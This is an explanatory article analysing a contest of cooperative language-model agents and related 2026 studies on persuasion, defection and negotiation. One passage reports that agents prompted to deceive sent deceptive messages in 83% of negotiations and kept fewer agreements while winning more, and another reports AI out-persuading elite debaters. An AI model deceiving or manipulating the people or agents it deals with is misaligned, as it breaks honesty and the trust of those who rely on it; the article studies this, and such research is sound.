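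Smith and colleagues conclude that there is considerable room for progress, but the amount is hard to judge because a cooperative group may be unable to reach the top of the range. In the invented strike, a worker's daily earnings run from 0 coins for striking in vain to 10 for working while the others strike. Each worker earns 6 coins if everyone strikes and 4 if nobody does, which gives rescaled scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Perfect cooperation therefore scores only 0.2 more than complete failure, and 0.426 would be a dismal result. It would be less bad in a scenario where an average group scores 0.3. The paper does not list the ranges of the real scenarios, so the overall average can't be read as a percentage of successful cooperation.

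### Five agents clearly better than the baseline

To compare the agents with the organisers' rational agent, Smith and colleagues used Beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1. Ordinary linear regression can predict impossible scores, such as 1.1. It also assumes that results scatter equally widely everywhere, although scores near 0 or 1 have little room to scatter. Beta regression avoids both problems. In simplified form, the comparison was:

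log(m / (1 − m)) = scenario effect + agent effect

Here m is the expected score of a given agent in a given scenario. The scenario effect accounts for some scenarios being harder than others. The agent effect is the agent's advantage over the rational agent, whose effect is zero. For example, a hypothetical agent effect of 0.2 would raise an expected score from 0.426 to 0.475.

Most agents did about as well as the rational agent or significantly worse. Only five did significantly better, although 15 had ranked above it in the first stage. The counts can differ because a ranking puts agents in order however small the gaps are. The lowest of the 15 was three Elo points above the rational agent, which gives it a 50.4% chance of beating it. The regression tests whether an agent's lead is larger than chance would easily explain, and for about ten of the 15 it was not. The regression also uses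 the size of the gap between scores, while Elo uses only which agent won.

Chance is unlikely to explain all five significant results. If every submission were only as good as the baseline, the rational agent, on average fewer than one of the 25 would look significantly better. But all 25 comparisons use the same scores for the rational agent, so if those scores were low by chance, every submission would look better by comparison.

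The formula gives each agent a single advantage across all scenarios, so an agent that was excellent at haggling and very poor at strikes could be rated equal to the baseline. The five agents therefore had the best averages but were not necessarily the most consistent across scenarios.

### Which skills went with low scores

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each substrate with the skills they expected it to require, so they could not have fitted the tags to the results. Smith and colleagues then used a second Beta regression to estimate how each tag affected the average agent's score.

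| Tag | What the agent has to do | Substrates with the tag | Score 10–20 points lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Convince others by reasoned argument | All except Haggling | Yes |
| Negotiation | Get the best outcome for itself by talking | Haggling, State Formation | Yes |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Notice and punish uncooperative acts | Reality Show, Labor Collective Action | Yes |
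| Convention following | Adopt shared norms | Reality Show | Yes |
| Coordination | Match its choices to those of others | Pub Coordination | Yes |
| Hidden information | Decide without knowing what others know | Pub Coordination | Not reported |
| Social networks | Handle relationships within a group | Pub Coordination | Not reported |
| Calculation | Work out payoffs | Reality Show, Haggling, Labor Collective Action | Not reported |

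The mostly negative effects show that scenarios with these tags were harder for the agents. Smith and colleagues take them as a sign that the contest tested the skills it was meant to test, but it is less clear that those skills made the scenarios harder.

The tags overlap heavily with the substrates, so their effects are hard to separate. If every scenario had exactly the tags of its substrate, "requires persuasion" would mean the same as "is not Haggling". But Haggling differs from the other substrates in many ways, such as having few players and a price as its outcome, and any of these differences could raise scores. There would also be only five substrate averages for estimating eight tag effects and a starting level. A Bayesian regression would still give an answer, but its built-in assumptions would determine how much of the difficulty it assigned to each tag.

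The tags probably varied somewhat between scenarios. The paper lists them only by substrate, and in that list coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination. If every scenario had the same tags as its substrate, a regression that treated the tags alike would have to give all three the same effect. But of these three, Smith and colleagues name only coordination among the five harmful tags. They say that the tags are in the contest's public code.

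Even with some variation, 14 scenarios are very few for separating eight skills. Running more agents, or running each agent more often, would not help much, because the tags differ only between scenarios. A better experiment would vary the need for one skill within a single substrate. In the strike, for example, the organisers could compare workers who already want to strike with workers who need convincing, while keeping the wages and rules the same.

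The findings on negotiation also seem inconsistent. The paper's introduction describes "moderate success in negotiation tasks", yet negotiation is one of the five tags associated with much lower scores. Both statements could be true, since the first is about some agents and the second is about the average agent. Agents may also have done fairly well in Haggling, which has the negotiation tag but not the persuasion tag, and badly in State Formation, which has both. Without average scores for each substrate, this remains a guess.

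### Estimating hidden abilities

Smith and colleagues also profiled each agent's abilities using Measurement Layouts, which are statistical models similar to those used for exams whose questions draw on several abilities. Each scenario has a set of demands, and each agent has hidden abilities that meet those demands to varying degrees. For example, two agents might both average 0.5 in scenarios that do not call for persuasion, but 0.45 and 0.3 in otherwise similar scenarios that do. The agent that scored 0.45 is probably the better persuader.

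The demands in this analysis were the tags, the substrate and the mode (resident or visitor). The researchers fitted the models to one part of the data and tested their predictions on the rest. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the rational agent. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, meaning they failed to recognise or punish players who let the group down.

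Measurement Layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. All three methods did better overall than always guessing an agent's average score, though for some agents none of them did. Smith and colleagues published profiles only for agents whose layout explained at least 35% of the variation in their test scores.

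XGBoost's lead suggests that the demands interact in ways the layouts don't capture. For example, persuasion might matter more for a lone visitor than for a majority of residents. The layouts tied with linear regression, so assuming hidden abilities did not make the predictions more accurate. The profiles may still be easier to interpret, but accurate predictions would not prove the interpretation right. The paper does not explain how the researchers divided the data. If runs of the same scenario ended up in both the training and test data, a model could do well by learning which scenarios were easy.

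They kept a tag for the profiles only if it was associated with lower scores. This fits the method, which assumes that a demand makes a task harder, but it excludes any tag that contradicts that assumption. The earlier regression does not have this problem, since it also produced at least one effect that was not negative.

The finding about persuasion may have a simpler explanation. Persuasion is the broadest tag, covering four of the five substrates. An agent that was merely better at following a long conversation would score higher in all four, and so could appear to be skilled at persuasion. The punishment tag covers only two substrates, Reality Show and Labor Collective Action, but both also have the persuasion and calculation tags.

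### The organisers' own caveats

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents were overfitted to the public scenarios, so the low scores may not reflect a basic limit on how well language models can cooperate. Overfitting is plausible, given the daily submissions and the public leaderboard. But the uncooperative co-players in the hidden scenarios and the mid-contest change of evaluation model could also have lowered the scores. Running the final agents on the public scenarios with the final model would show how much of the drop came from the change of scenarios.

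The organisers also acknowledge that they had results from only one model, Gemma 2, and that it sometimes produced no meaningful output. An agent that answers with nonsense will not persuade anyone, whatever its strategy. Finally, the 14 scenarios cover only a small part of the situations in which cooperation matters, and all of them took place in text, without tone of voice, facial expressions or images.

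### Newer models on related tasks

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the contest's scenarios on a newer model, although they are public and Smith and colleagues supplied the agents' code. During development, some teams compared Gemma models of different sizes, including one with 27 billion parameters, but the paper gives no scores for them. The best available evidence comes from studies of newer models on tasks that resemble parts of the contest.

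Newer models are much more persuasive than the contest's results might suggest. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

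Changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is different from getting a group to act together. In the contest's strike, the persuader has to convince other characters, also played by language models, to risk their wages, and has to keep its own promises. The outcome also depends on how many join in. The AI in the persuasion study benefited from writing far more than its human rivals, averaging 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The contest limited the length of agents' outputs, so a newer model might not get the full benefit of writing more there.

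How often newer models cooperate depends heavily on the rules. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four classic dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each to maximise its own points. When a game was played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning mode was on or off, although earlier studies had linked defection to stronger reasoning.

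The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The payoffs below are averaged across models and games, and scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One game, nothing added | 0.07 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, with their past moves visible | 0.32 |
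| New partners each round, with their past partners' records visible too | 0.23 |
| A mediator to whom players can hand over their decision | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on players' actions | 0.80 |

In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single game, defecting always brings one point more, so a model that defects is following its instructions. Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice, as in the invented strike. The study's repeated version had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, for an average of five rounds. Against a partner who defects for good once betrayed, steady cooperation earns an expected 10 points, while defecting from the start earns 7.

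The contest was closer to the repeated games, since its characters could talk and often met again, and the organisers designed most scenarios to reward cooperation. A model that follows incentives might do well there, but it might also exploit naive altruists, which the contest's scoring would sometimes have rewarded. The low payoffs with changing partners are less encouraging for a contest about cooperating with strangers. However, Tewolde and colleagues gave the models explicit payoffs, while the contest's agents had to infer the stakes from a story.

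Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found more signs of cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Four newer models were prompted to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the game, which then competed in a simulated population where successful types spread. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies were the most frequent winners in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompting style, and neutral ones narrowly led in the other two. Because the prompts specified which attitude to adopt, the result shows that the models' cooperative strategies were effective but gives little evidence of whether the models would choose to cooperate.

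### Better prompts, and better deception

The contest's premise was that a good scaffold could improve an agent without changing its model. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found support for this with newer models. They built a game similar to the board game Risk, in which four players negotiate privately, make non-binding promises and try to conquer two secretly assigned regions. Unmodified agents won 22.2% of games, while agents that could not negotiate won only 12.3%, so temporary alliances helped.

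Three changes to the prompts each raised the win rate. The unmodified agents won 36 of 162 games. Agents told to bargain harder won 50 (30.9%), as did agents told to seek more military support from opponents, and agents told to deceive when necessary won 53 (32.7%). The differences between the three prompts are negligible. The deception prompt also raised the share of negotiations in which the agent sent a deceptive message from 21% to 83%, and lowered the share of agreements the agent kept from 71% to 62%.

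Only one player can win this game, so every alliance eventually has to end, whereas in most of the contest's scenarios all the players could gain together. The higher win rates show that a few lines of instructions can still matter a good deal with newer models, but they are not evidence of better cooperation, and the agents that won most often were also less reliable partners.

### Do language models have anything at stake?

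*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) offers a more fundamental explanation for the contest's results. Language models learn by predicting text, and a predictor neither gains nor loses from the events it describes. Cooperation is a problem only for those who could benefit by letting others down. On this view, a model can describe cooperation fluently without ever having had to practise it. The paper cites the contest's finding that few agents did well across very different situations. Downes and colleagues would expect this of agents whose strategies came from descriptions rather than experience.

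The contest's results fit this argument, but they fit other explanations just as well, including a small model, overfitting and unfamiliar co-players. An agent also doesn't need to care about its payoff to act on it. The models in *CoopEval* defected when defection gave them a higher payoff and cooperated much more when the rules rewarded cooperation. Downes and colleagues accept that better reasoning can make models follow stated incentives more closely, but maintain that this doesn't give a model interests of its own. This distinction matters for the contest's scores only if it changes what agents do.

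One test used 540 agents based on three models. In groups of four, the agents drew supplies from a common store over eight periods. Some started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units each period and left the game if the reserve ran out. To survive, they had to draw an average of at least 13.75 units per period. Between 22% and 32% of these agents, depending on the model, drew too little and went bankrupt. None of the 540 agents later stated a strategy of always taking the maximum, whereas about 30% of people in a comparable experiment were free riders.

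Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment contained no real dilemma, although the agents seemed to cooperate to the point of ruining themselves. The store always supplied whatever an agent requested, even when it was empty, so no agent's choices could affect another's. The bankruptcies suggest that the agents followed the story about sharing and neglected to calculate what they needed to survive, though poor planning could also explain them. Downes and colleagues propose a stronger test that would compare ordinary language models with models trained on the consequences of their own choices, in mixed-motive games where players can harm one another.
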